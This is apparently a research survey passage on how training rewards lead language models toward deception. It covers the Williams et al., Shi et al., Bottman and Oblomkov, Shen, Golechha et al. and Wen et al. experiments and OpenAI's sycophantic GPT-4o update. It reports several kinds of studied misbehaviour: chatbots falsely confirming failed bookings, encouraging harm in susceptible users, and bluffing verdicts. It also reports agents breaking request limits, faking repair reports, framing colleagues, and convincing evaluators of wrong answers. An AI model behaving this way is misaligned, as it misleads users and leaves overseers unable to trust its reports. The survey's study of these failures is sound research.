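The simulated customers in the shop all reacted in much the same way. Real users differ, and a chatbot may be able to tell them apart. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when it can, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already received safety training, and rewarded it based on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Another copy of the same model played most of the users, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played the rest. In each round, the researchers had the chatbot talk with these users, then trained it on the conversations with especially high or low ratings.

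The clearest case of deception came from a booking task. The chatbot tried to make a booking, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs down when the chatbot mentioned the error. Over training, the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as though it had never tried, or to talk the user out of the trip. This resembles the hidden error messages in Lang and colleagues' example, but here a model found the strategy during training.

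The other three tasks produced a mixture of flattery and manipulation. Users who asked political questions rewarded agreement, and the chatbot came to endorse even extreme views. In another task, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Williams and colleagues designed these users to enjoy it if they tried it and to rate the chatbot higher afterwards, and the chatbot learned to leave out the risks. They call this setup unrealistic. In the therapy task, users who strongly wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use, rewarded encouragement, and the chatbot learned to give it. Such encouragement is harmful, but it is deceptive only if it leaves the user with a false belief, for instance about the risks.

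For the therapy task, the researchers also divided the users into two groups. Some had background descriptions implying that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded encouragement of harmful behavior. The others had descriptions implying independence and rewarded sound advice. The trained chatbot encouraged harm mainly in the first group and treated the second appropriately, even when only 2 percent of users were in the first group.

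The rarity of susceptible users offers little protection, because a chatbot can gain approval by treating them differently. Suppose 98 percent of users give a thumbs up to sound advice and the other 2 percent to encouragement. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice pleases 98 percent of them, but one that can tell the groups apart can please them all. To learn this, it needs only some cue that separates the groups, and the result held even when the descriptions did not call the susceptible users gullible. In practice, the cue might be weaker than a description supplied at the start, or take longer to appear in a conversation.

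Selective behavior is also hard to detect. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the chatbot trained with 2 percent susceptible users scored no worse than the original model. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful behavior in the therapy task, even when those examples made up as much as 75 percent of the data. The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking task, this stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead. When a trained therapy chatbot was allowed to write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, so a monitor looking for stated bad intentions would have found few. Training had never directly rewarded that reasoning.

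Similar behavior appeared in several of Google's Gemma 2 models, including one more than three times as large, so it is not limited to one small model. But no real users supplied ratings. The researchers wrote the susceptibility into the prompts, so the experiment shows how training with such users affects a model, not how common they are. The simulated users also don't remember earlier conversations. A real traveler who arrived at the airport without a ticket would doubt the next confirmation, and that doubt would reduce the reward for hiding errors, as with Lang and colleagues' rater.

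### Users and paid annotators

Developers collect human approval from paid annotators and from users, and the two sources create different opportunities to deceive. Paid annotators, such as InstructGPT's contractors, compare answers to someone else's request. The model usually has no information about which annotator will read its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators on average. Users rate answers to their own requests, often after revealing a lot about themselves, which makes the targeting in the therapy task possible. Williams and colleagues note that annotators who chat with the model themselves are an exception, because they reveal similar cues.

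Developers still like user ratings because they are free to collect and reflect what keeps people using a product. Williams and colleagues expect annotators to be harder to game than users, so they cite *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, which tested real evaluators, as a conservative estimate of what could happen with users.

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and it started withdrawing the update four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback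 probably amplified the shift. OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which led to responses that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

The ratings here came from real people, unlike those in the simulations. But OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and it did not report results for a version trained without the new reward. It also did not report that the updated model made more false claims about facts or about its own work. The case is good evidence that rewarding user approval can push a deployed model toward pleasing people, but weaker evidence that it produces deception. It also shows that user approval is a poor way to detect the problems that training on approval causes. Before release, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it,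 and OpenAI went ahead although some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off.

### The 43 percent figure

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that models deceive in about 26 percent of dialogue turns by default, and that models trained with human feedback "still exhibit deception at a rate of 43% on average". The two figures appear to come from different measures, so the gap between them may not show the effect of human-feedback training.

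The 26 percent matches the average share of turns that an AI judge marked as deceptive. The 43 percent matches the average of a score called belief misalignment, which follows what happens to a listener. One language model, for instance a house seller, talks to another, the buyer, and the researchers estimate the buyer's beliefs before the conversation ($b_0$) and after the seller's $n$ messages ($b_n$). With $\phi$ as the true facts, each coded 0 or 1, the score is

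$$R = \frac{1}{n}\big(\lVert \phi - b_n \rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b_0 \rVert_1\big)$$

where the double bars add up the errors over all the facts. A positive score means that the listener ended up further from the truth. Suppose a buyer starts out undecided, at 0.5, on whether the roof is new (it isn't) and whether the street is quiet (it is). One message from the seller raises both beliefs to 0.9. The total error was 0.5 + 0.5 before and is 0.9 + 0.1 after, so the score is zero, although the buyer now believes a falsehood about the roof.

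Abdulhai and colleagues rescale the scores to between 0 and 1. If the rescaling is linear, a listener whose beliefs did not change scores 0.5, and an average of 0.43 would mean that listeners ended up slightly closer to the truth. Either way, the average is not the share of turns, conversations or statements that were deceptive. On 60 dialogues, the measure's correlation with people's ratings of deceptiveness was 0.79, higher than for the four other measures tested.

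The study includes scores from before tuning for only two models, both versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. The scores below come from conversations in which nobody had told the model to deceive.

| Task | 8B base | 8B tuned | 70B base | 70B tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling a house | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Nutrition advice | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Asking for a charity donation | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
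| Bargaining over items | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Averaged over the four tasks, the two tuned models score 0.39 and their base versions 0.43. All six tuned models in the study average 0.41. The headline figure therefore doesn't show that human-feedback training made models more deceptive, and the tuned models in these pairs were slightly less deceptive on average. Abdulhai and colleagues write that tuned models often become more deceptive in both house selling and bargaining, but these pairs support that claim only for house selling. The increase there is large, in a task where a false impression helps a sale. Human feedback may not be the cause, though, because tuning also includes imitating sample answers. The researchers also suggest that base models may mislead less in this task because they can't fully engage in its strategy.

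The same team also trained Llama-3.1-8B on the house-selling task with a reward for keeping belief misalignment low. Its misalignment score fell to 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard tuned version, but its success at the task also fell, from 0.52 to 0.40. Both this experiment and the one with the misleading shop assistant used PPO and relied on language models for judgments, but here the reward compared the listener's beliefs with the facts about the house.

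## Experiments that reward passing an automated check

In the experiments below, a program alone determines the reward, without people, reward models or AI judges. If a model becomes less honest under this training, the cause cannot be a judge that is easily fooled. In the simplest experiment, the program's scores are all correct.

### An answer key and problems without an answer

Somebody writes the whole numbers from 1 up to some limit on a blackboard and erases one of them. The remaining numbers average 35 7/17, so the limit was 69 and the erased number was 7. Unless the problem says that the numbers start at 1, it has more than one answer, because they could also run from 27 to 44 with 37 erased.

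In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested models on altered problems of this kind. They trained four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using PPO on about 40,000 competition problems. A simple rule gave 1 point if the final answer matched the key and 0 otherwise. They prompted each model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. On the blackboard problem, one trained model assumed without grounds that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

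After this training, the models answered "I don't know" to at most 2 percent of the altered problems. Shi and colleagues report that training could cut refusals by more than 80 percent. Kalai and colleagues' argument about guessing explains why, since a guess sometimes earns a point and admitting ignorance never does. The training problems all had answers, so training never rewarded the models for inventing an answer to an unanswerable problem. They learned not to abstain on solvable problems and carried the habit over to unanswerable ones. Both reward accounts allow for this result under a perfect checker, so it doesn't help us choose between them.

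To fix this, the researchers replaced 10 percent of the training problems with unanswerable versions and gave a point for "I don't know" only on those. The table shows results, in percent, for ordinary training and for training with this mixture.

| Model | Refuses unanswerable math problems | Refuses unanswerable factual questions | Solves AMC 2023 contest problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 73 | 1 → 94 | 55 → 47 |
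| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2 → 90 | 9 → 99 | 57 → 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 75 | 1 → 70 | 15 → 12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 1 | 16 → 35 | 57 → 47 |

The added problems were mathematical, but the three larger models learned to refuse factual questions too, such as where all aliens are located. The smallest model hardly improved on the math problems and still lost 10 points on the contest. The contest has only 40 problems, and on the four other math tests no model lost more than 5 points. All the answerable questions were mathematical, so the study doesn't show whether the models also began to refuse factual questions they could have answered.

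Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested a penalty for wrong answers, the remedy implied by the guessing arithmetic. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model got 70 percent of grade-school math problems right when it answered, which puts the break-even penalty at 2.34 points. With penalties below that, the model kept answering nearly everything. With a penalty four times the break-even level, it learned to say "I don't know" to at least 99 percent of problems, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. On those problems the claim of ignorance was presumably false, and no checker could have tested it. By the guessing arithmetic, the model should still have answered whenever it was sure, but it learned a blanket response instead.

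The outcome also depends on how the model improves during training. The model still answered 94 percent of problems at 1.25 times the break-even penalty, because its accuracy had risen above the 75 percent needed to make answering worthwhile.

### When bluffing pays better than trying

Bottman and Oblomkov based one of their experiments on the fact that tests can show that a program is wrong but not that it is right. A model reads a short Python function with its specification and judges whether the function is correct. If it calls the function correct, it earns a reward of $b$ and nothing checks the claim. If it calls the function buggy, it must supply a counterexample, an input on which the function fails. A program runs that input through the function and through a correct reference version. The model earns $r$ if the reference works and the function does something different, and nothing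 otherwise.

Half of the functions are correct and half contain a small planted error. One faulty function is supposed to return the $n$-th term of an arithmetic progression, but multiplies the step by $n-2$ instead of $n-1$. For a progression that starts at 1 and rises by 2, it gives 7 as the fifth term rather than 9, so that input is a valid counterexample. Calling this function correct is a bluff that earns $b$.

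Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately let faulty functions earn reward. They had tests that caught every planted error but did not use those tests to compute the reward, so that each faulty function would represent one whose error a real test suite misses.

Suppose the model gives $n$ answers on a faulty function. Of these, $k$ are bluffs, and the rest are attempts at a counterexample, each of which succeeds with probability $p$. An attempt earns $pr$ on average, so the average reward in the group is

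$$\bar{R} = \frac{kb + (n-k)\,pr}{n}$$

The training algorithm is GRPO. Subtracting $\bar{R}$ from each expected reward gives the expected advantages:

$$A_{\text{bluff}} = \frac{n-k}{n}(b - pr) \qquad A_{\text{attempt}} = \frac{k}{n}(pr - b)$$

Both change sign where $pr = b$. In every group that contains bluffs and attempts, training favors the attempts if $pr/b$ is above 1 and the bluffs if it is below 1. The baseline rule is therefore that honesty survives when

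$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

The code model, a version of Qwen2.5-Coder with 3 billion parameters, started with $p = 0.735$, so $r/b$ has to exceed 1/0.735, or about 1.36. The experiments set $b$ at 0.3, so the reward for a confirmed counterexample must exceed 0.41. If it were only 0.3, the same as for the unchecked verdict, the model would learn to bluff, because its honest attempts fail about a quarter of the time. An attempt would then be worth 0.22 on average, and in a group with four bluffs and four attempts, each bluff would have an expected advantage of +0.04 and each attempt −0.04.

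The rule applies to a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's average but, unlike DeepSeek's version, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that dividing by it would lower the threshold for one of their models to about $r = b$, but they didn't test this by training a model that way.

### Why honesty first falls and can later overshoot

The baseline rule leaves out the correct functions. On these, "correct" is true and always earns $b$, while no counterexample can succeed, so training pushes the model toward saying "correct". One network gives all the verdicts, and part of that push carries over to the faulty functions. Bottman and Oblomkov derive an approximate condition for a single training step to make the model more honest. For the code task it is

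$$\frac{\tilde{p}\,r}{b} > 1 + \kappa \qquad \kappa = s\,\frac{W_o}{W_t}$$

Here $W_t$ measures how undecided the model is on the faulty functions, and $W_o$ measures the same for the correct ones. A function that the model calls buggy with probability $h$ adds $h(1-h)$, which is 0.25 when $h = 0.5$ and zero when $h$ is 0 or 1. The factor $s$ compares the effect of an update on a correct function with that of an update on a faulty function, where the effect is how far the update moves the verdict on another faulty function. The term $\tilde{p}$ is the success rate of counterexamples, weighted toward the functions on which the model is undecided.

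Before training, the code model was about equally uncertain about both kinds of function ($W_o/W_t = 1.04$), and $s$ was 0.89, so $\kappa$ was about 0.92. In terms of the ordinary success rate, honesty should rise from the first step only if $pr/b$ is above about 2.1. As the model becomes more certain of its verdicts on the correct functions, $W_o$ shrinks and this threshold falls back toward 1. A run whose $pr/b$ starts between 1 and 2.1 should therefore become less honest at first and recover later, if it is still making some attempts by then.

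The carry-over also works in the opposite direction. If the reward for counterexamples is high enough, the push toward "buggy" from faulty functions outweighs the push from correct functions, and the model starts to call correct functions buggy too. Measurements of this model put that threshold at a $pr/b$ of about 2.15 to 2.2, barely above the level at which honesty should rise from the start.

Before training, the code model correctly classified 66 percent of faulty functions and 80 percent of correct ones. Each row below describes one training run.

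| $pr/b$ | Faulty functions called buggy, step 10 (%) | Step 30 (%) | Step 100 (%) | Correct functions called correct, step 100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1.25 | 26 | 0 | 39 | 97 |
| 2.00 | 51 | 70 | 74 | 79 |
| 3.00 | 87 | 100 | 93 | 45 |

The run at 1.25 fell to zero, then began to climb and was still climbing when training ended. To check that the correct functions caused the dip, the researchers repeated the run with only faulty functions. At step 10, the model called 92 percent of the faulty functions buggy, compared with 26 percent in the original run. But by step 30 it also called every correct function in the test set buggy, since nothing in training had discouraged that.

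At a ratio of 3, the model labeled fewer than half of the correct functions as correct. Labeling a correct function "buggy" never earns a reward, so these errors are a side effect of rewarding the "buggy" label on functions that do have bugs. The general proxy account doesn't cover them, because it traces false outputs to the reward those outputs earn.

### Checked pay and random pay

If only the expected reward mattered, checking the evidence would have the same effect as giving rewards at random with the same average. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on logic puzzles. The model receives some facts and if-then rules and must say whether a goal follows from them. It supports a yes with a proof and a no with a list of everything that does follow. A bluff is the claim that the goal follows when it doesn't. A program could verify either answer, but the researchers gave a reward of $b$ to claims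 without a valid proof to imitate the code task.

In the control runs, called a lottery, a model that says the goal doesn't follow receives $r$ with probability equal to its success rate before training, whether or not its list is right. The expected reward is therefore the same under the lottery and the checker at the start, but improving raises it only under the checker.

At a ratio of 0.95, which the baseline rule puts slightly too low for honesty, four checked runs started out 99 percent honest and fell to lows between 6 and 48 percent. They then recovered, and after 160 steps they gave the honest verdict on 68 to 85 percent of the puzzles where the goal doesn't follow. All four lottery runs ended at 1 percent or less. Under the checker, the model's success rate on fresh puzzles rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which lifted $pr/b$ above 1 while the model was still making enough attempts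 to benefit. Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race between attempts getting better and bluffs crowding them out. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, every lottery run collapsed, while five checked runs survived and two ended in between.

This suggests starting training with a high reward and lowering it later. On harder puzzles, a model first trained to produce valid proofs and lists stayed at least 67 percent honest in three runs at a given reward level. Without that first phase, the model's honesty fell to between 4 and 15 percent at the same reward level and ended at no more than 47 percent.

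The next table summarizes the results by task. "Collapse" means a run ended with at most 20 percent honest answers, and "survival" means it ended with at least 60 percent. For each outcome, the last two columns give the nearest ratio at which every checked run ended that way. On the math problems, honesty means continuing to answer.

| Task and model | $p$ before training | Collapse at $pr/b$ | Survival at $pr/b$ |
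|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, easier | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Logic puzzles, harder | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Grade-school math with abstention | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run above 1 collapsed on any task. The rule is a useful guide for these models, but the code results leave a wide gap between collapse and survival, and many entries are based on a single run.

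Some false verdicts could also be ordinary mistakes. The code model had already missed a third of the faulty functions before training, so "bluff" is too strong a word for some of its later false verdicts. The logic puzzles give better evidence, because on the easier ones the model started out 99 percent honest and fell to zero in some runs. In the models from those runs, a probe fitted before training could still tell the two kinds of puzzle apart.

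These results favor the general proxy account over the approval account, since false claims became more common even though nobody read them. The claims would mislead a user who relied on them, but they fall short of deception in the strict sense because a program rewarded them regardless of what anyone came to believe. The puzzles also show that the increase came more from rewarding false claims than from using an automated check. When the researchers rewarded only valid proofs and lists, the models stayed at least 90 percent honest throughout training.

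### More real work, or only a better report

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) studied agents that use tools to complete longer tasks. The starting model was Qwen3.5-4B, which has 4 billion parameters. The instructions stated the rules of each task, but the tools allowed the agent to break them. Shen kept only tasks that an agent could complete within the rules but could get a higher reward for by breaking them, so these false incentives were also deliberate.

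In one task, the agent finishes computing jobs using local resources and requests to an external service. It is allowed a limited number of requests, but extra requests let it finish more jobs. The reward measures the work it actually completed. Training increased that work under both a tight limit and a generous one, but it also made the agent exceed the tight limit much more often.

In the other task, the agent repairs something and publishes evidence that the repair passed its checks. The reward depends on the published report, which the agent can improve without doing the repair, for example by submitting an outdated result. During training, the reported score approached its maximum while the amount of actual repair declined. The agent had learned to produce false reports because these were rewarded. This task is similar to the script that rewards a log without errors, since both base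 the reward on a record the agent can alter.

The cheating in the first task was not in itself deceptive, because the agent's output was genuine. A developer who looked only at the quality of the work would have seen steady improvement. In the second task, a developer who read the reports would also have seen improvement, although the repairs were getting worse. Only an independent inspection of the repairs would have shown the decline.

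Shen also varied how often breaking the rules was profitable. In the request task, when it was profitable in only a quarter of the training tasks, the agent at first broke the limit profitably in 18.8 percent of test attempts, compared with 81.3 percent after the same amount of training on tasks where it was always profitable. After 128 updates on the one-quarter mixture, the rate reached 97.9 percent, or 47 of 48 attempts. That run used only 256 different training tasks, with eight attempts at each. A violation counted as profitable only if it earned more than any rule-abiding strategy could. Because every test attempt had a restricted limit that gave the agent an incentive to break it, the 97.9 percent does not measure how often agents break rules in ordinary use.

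### The effect of a simple penalty

The remedy in Shen's experiments is to subtract 1 from the reward if the agent broke any rule during the task. This penalty makes following the rules the best strategy if it exceeds what the agent can gain by breaking them. For example, if the best permitted plan earned 0.7 and the best forbidden one 0.95 (invented numbers), any penalty above 0.25 would make the permitted plan the better choice.

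The table gives the results for the request task, with 48 attempts under each limit. The last two rows measure completed work on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Before training | Trained on task reward | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the tight limit profitably | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Broke the tight limit at all | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Work under the tight limit | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
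| Work under the generous limit | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Under the generous limit, the agent completed more work than before training and used the additional requests it was allowed, so the penalty did not simply make it timid. The agent also carried some of this caution to a different kind of task, in which the rules for valid evidence changed while it was working. Among agents trained on resource tasks, those trained with the penalty finished 89.1 percent of the new tasks without a violation, compared with 53.1 percent for those trained on task reward only. The penalty worked less well when Shen applied it to an agent that had already learned to break the rules, where it reduced the violations without eliminating them.

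The penalty depends on a complete record of violations, which an artificial environment can supply. In ordinary training, a developer can't penalize a false report they overlook. Like the late ratings in the shopping experiment, the penalty works by giving the scorer information it previously lacked.

### Small models and planted incentives

An experiment with a planted incentive can show that the incentive is enough to produce a behavior, and under what conditions, but not how common such incentives are in commercial training. Shen suspects that some exposure to them is effectively unavoidable when companies train on very large collections of tasks, but doesn't measure it. Shi and colleagues planted no incentive and found more guessing, so ordinary rewards can reduce admissions of ignorance even when false answers are never rewarded.

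Every model so far in this section has 8 billion parameters or fewer. Small models are useful for this work because researchers can repeat a run many times and change one payoff at a time. A larger model's response to the same reward is hard to predict. It should find valid counterexamples more often, which raises $p$ and the expected payoff for honesty, but it may also find gaps in the checks that a small model would miss. Shen expects more capable models to learn subtler violations, but calls this a conjecture. Bottman and Oblomkov leave open whether their threshold holds at larger scale.

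### From passing tests to framing a colleague

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes an attempt by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute to reproduce a result from Anthropic. According to the paper, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic had found that models which learned reward hacking in the company's own coding environments also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Outsiders don't have Claude's weights or the details of its training, so the institute's team repeated the experiment on public programming problems, using open models with up to 120 billion parameters.

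Golechha and colleagues made the automated tests vulnerable to three known tricks, so that a model could pass without solving the problem. A program rewarded models for passing the tests and, with a smaller weight, for putting their reasoning in the required format. No judge read the solutions. For some models, the prompt described the tricks and asked the model not to use them. Others had previously trained on about 70,000 artificial documents that described the tricks. For comparison, the team trained models in the same way with the tricks disabled. This baseline separates the effect of learning to cheat from the general effect of reinforcement learning on programming problems.

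The trained models then took several misalignment tests. The largest effect was on Frame Colleague, a test about framing a co-worker. This test bears more directly on deception than a coding trick does, because framing someone means giving other people a false belief about them. An AI judge decided which answers were misaligned, but its judgments did not affect the reward. The figures below are the percentages of misaligned answers on this test, with a slash between separate runs.

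| Model | Tricks described in the prompt | Tricks described in training documents | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 18 / 18 | 65 / 39 | 44 / 71 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | 27 | 25 / 15 | 16 |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | 4 | did not learn the tricks | 0 |

The prompt column shows only the runs with the most serious misalignment, so it overstates the typical result. The combination in the last column resulted from a configuration mistake. In the runs with documents only, both Olmo models framed the colleague significantly more often than their baselines. The smaller Olmo model's two runs in that setting differed only in their random seed, yet one reached 65 percent and the other 39 percent.

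The kind of misalignment also varied between models. OpenAI's smaller GPT-OSS model rarely framed the colleague when the prompt described the tricks, but it gave misaligned answers 18 percent of the time on a test of disrupting a monitor. The 120-billion-parameter version showed hardly any increase over its baseline in the same setting. When given both the documents and the prompt, the larger model learned the tricks but its overall misalignment score fell, so larger models were not always more misaligned. OpenAI had already given the GPT-OSS models their full post-training, which may have made them more resistant, but the experiment can't separate the effect of training history from that of size because the models differed in both.

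The training documents may account for part of the effect. In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model and the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model, training on the documents raised the overall misalignment score before any reinforcement learning. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, the baseline without usable tricks also became slightly more misaligned, so the 65 percent figure makes the model's overall increase look more certain than it is.

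None of the three accounts predicts this pattern well. Nobody rewarded a model for framing a colleague, so high scores can't explain why the behavior spread, and there was no judge to deceive. If learning to cheat caused it, the models generalized from one kind of misconduct to another. The effect of the documents fits the other-mechanism account better, because it came from text the models were trained on.

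Golechha and colleagues conclude that the models consistently learned reward hacking but that this led to "inconsistent emergent misalignment". *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a later post by other researchers, summarizes the reproduction in the same way. Several things may explain the inconsistency. In some runs the written reasoning did not mention the trick the model was using, and Golechha and colleagues warn that this may have hidden misalignment from their tests. They also point out that a model can memorize three tricks one by one, and they suspect that a greater variety of tricks would force it to learn a general habit of seeking reward, which might affect its behavior in more situations.

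## The same model trained on human judgment and on correct answers

The experiments on approval and those on automated checks used different models, tasks and measures of honesty, so differences between their results may have little to do with the reward. A cleaner test is to train copies of one model, each with a different reward, and have people judge the answers of both. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They mainly found that models trained on a stand-in for human judgment became better at convincing people of wrong answers. An appendix reports the results of training the same starting models on correct answers instead.

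### Three rewards

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. $R^*$ is true correctness, which the developers want. $R^{\text{human}}$ is the verdict of a person working under a time limit. $R^{\text{train}}$ is the proxy reward, which automatically imitates that verdict.

The model learns only from $R^{\text{train}}$, so to fool people it has to find tricks that both raise this proxy and work on human readers. In much of the earlier work on reward hacking, models found tricks that raised the proxy but did not fool people. For instance, a model trained on an automatic score for summaries learned to write barely readable text that any person would reject.

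The researchers measured how often outputs were correct, how often people approved them and how often people judged wrongly. They also measured how often people approved outputs that were in fact wrong:

$$\text{false approval rate} = P(R^{\text{human}} = 1 \mid R^* = 0)$$

They calculated this rate only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so they were comparing how convincing its two wrong answers to each question were.

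### Two tasks and 45 evaluators

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model, Llama-2-7B, was given the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, chose between them and wrote an argument for its choice. It was first trained to imitate 531 sample answers with arguments. Wen and colleagues then trained it with PPO against one of two reward models. The task-specific reward model was trained on about 8,500 human evaluations of answers and arguments, and the general one on about 39,000 preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models.

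The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. The starting model was DeepSeek-Coder-7B, which had been trained to imitate reference solutions. A program counted as correct if it passed every test.

For the reading task, the team hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could see the passage and had three minutes per question. Reading a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes at an ordinary pace, so they could only search for the relevant part. For the programming task, ten computing students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators didn't know which version of the model had produced an output, and they earned more for correct verdicts. They rated their confidence that the output was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent, and anything above 50 counted as approval.

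The table shows the results on 250 questions per task, before and after training on the proxy.

| Training reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' errors (%) | Wrong outputs approved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Programming, proxy reward | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

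Wen and colleagues found that correctness barely improved in any of the three setups, and it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong about the trained model's answers more often than if they had guessed at random. Evaluators put in as much effort as before, using the full three minutes for both versions on the reading task and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Most evaluators made more errors on the trained model's work, including nine of the ten programmers, but with so few programmers, their result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

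On the reading task, the model already invented evidence before training, but evaluators often found it irrelevant or nonsensical. The trained model invented more plausible evidence, including statistics that one evaluator cited as the reason for agreeing with it. It also argued more consistently, whereas the starting model sometimes shifted from defending one answer to defending the other. This fits a mixture of causes, in which pretraining or imitation produces the false statements and the reward selects the convincing ones.

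### Training on correct answers

For the comparison, Wen and colleagues replaced the proxy with $R^*$, which rewarded the model only for choosing the right answer on the reading task and only for passing every APPS test on the programming task. People then judged the results on 160 of the 250 questions.

Correctness rose on both tasks. Approval rose only slightly or fell, and false approvals increased much less than they had under the proxy. The same starting models, trained on the same tasks, became much more misleading when rewarded by the proxy than when rewarded for correct answers. This difference is hard to explain on the other-mechanism account, because both versions had the same pretraining and imitated the same examples.

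The reading result needs careful interpretation, though, because the answer key scored only the model's choice. Training on it therefore didn't teach the model to argue persuasively or to admit that its evidence was weak. Evaluators generally found the arguments unconvincing and tended to select "unsure," at 50 percent confidence. Because "unsure" doesn't count as approval, a poor explanation lowers the false approval rate even if it is no more honest than a good one. It also lowers approval of correct answers.

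The benefit was clearer on the programming task, where evaluators became more confident and their confidence matched the facts better. The model's only output on this task was the program, so the reward applied to everything the evaluators saw.

### A "human" reward made of two unit tests

The programming task had too few human evaluations to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues based a proxy reward on how people checked programs in a pilot study. Those people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests. The proxy reward is therefore 1 if a program passes the two simplest APPS tests for the problem and 0 otherwise. The simplest tests are those that most of the starting model's programs passed.

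This proxy's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, compared with 0.63 between one evaluator and another and 0.49 for the full test suite. The proxy was therefore a reasonable imitation of a hurried programmer, but no person or reward model scored any program during training. This report counts it as verifiable-reward training with a checker that incorrect programs could pass.

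The programming half of the study thus compares a weak automated checker with two tests to a stronger one with about 34, rather than comparing human with automated reward. Evaluators' approval of wrong programs rose from 29.6 to 47.9 percent, although the training reward came from tests, which can't be persuaded. This result counts against the approval account, which predicts that a model trained with an incomplete checker will exploit the gaps without becoming more misleading toward people.

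The evaluators missed the same kinds of errors as the checker. In one case, the starting model's program passed 58.3 percent of the APPS tests, and its clear structure let the evaluator find the faulty function. The trained model's program for the same problem passed only 26.8 percent, but its nested loops and conditions were hard to follow. The evaluator resorted to writing tests, and the program passed all of them.

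The result is limited because the checker was a simulated human, chosen because it misses what people miss. A checker with different gaps, such as one that a program could switch off, might reward work that a person would reject at a glance. A defender of the approval account could raise this objection, but it depends on which errors escape the check, regardless of who performs it, which is close to the general proxy account. Programmers also write many of the tests used in ordinary training, so checkers and human reviewers may often have the same blind spots. The result would not be deception in the strict sense in either case.

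The tests are the stronger checker, but they miss errors too. *HardTestGen* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60 percent of the programs that pass the APPS tests are wrong. That share presumably depends on who or what wrote the programs, but some of the apparent gain in correctness may come from wrong programs that passed the tests. The evidence of false approvals is more reliable, because a program that fails a valid test is certainly wrong.

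So only the reading task compares a reward derived from human judgments with an answer key, and it also has the more serious faults.

### The dispute over the reading task

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the study's code and reran part of it. They accept that training on human feedback can create incentives to mislead (Carroll had worked on the experiments by Williams and colleagues), but they dispute that the study's result came from a standard training procedure.

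Its main finding is that the model saw very little of each passage during training, because the code cut every passage to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify whether the remaining text was enough to settle the question, and it classified the text as insufficient in 88.6 percent of the training examples and 86.4 percent of the validation examples. A perfect reader who guessed whenever the text was insufficient would get only about 57 percent of the validation questions right (the 13.6 percent with enough text plus half of the rest). The model therefore had almost no room to improve by answering correctly more often, although it could still improve its arguments.

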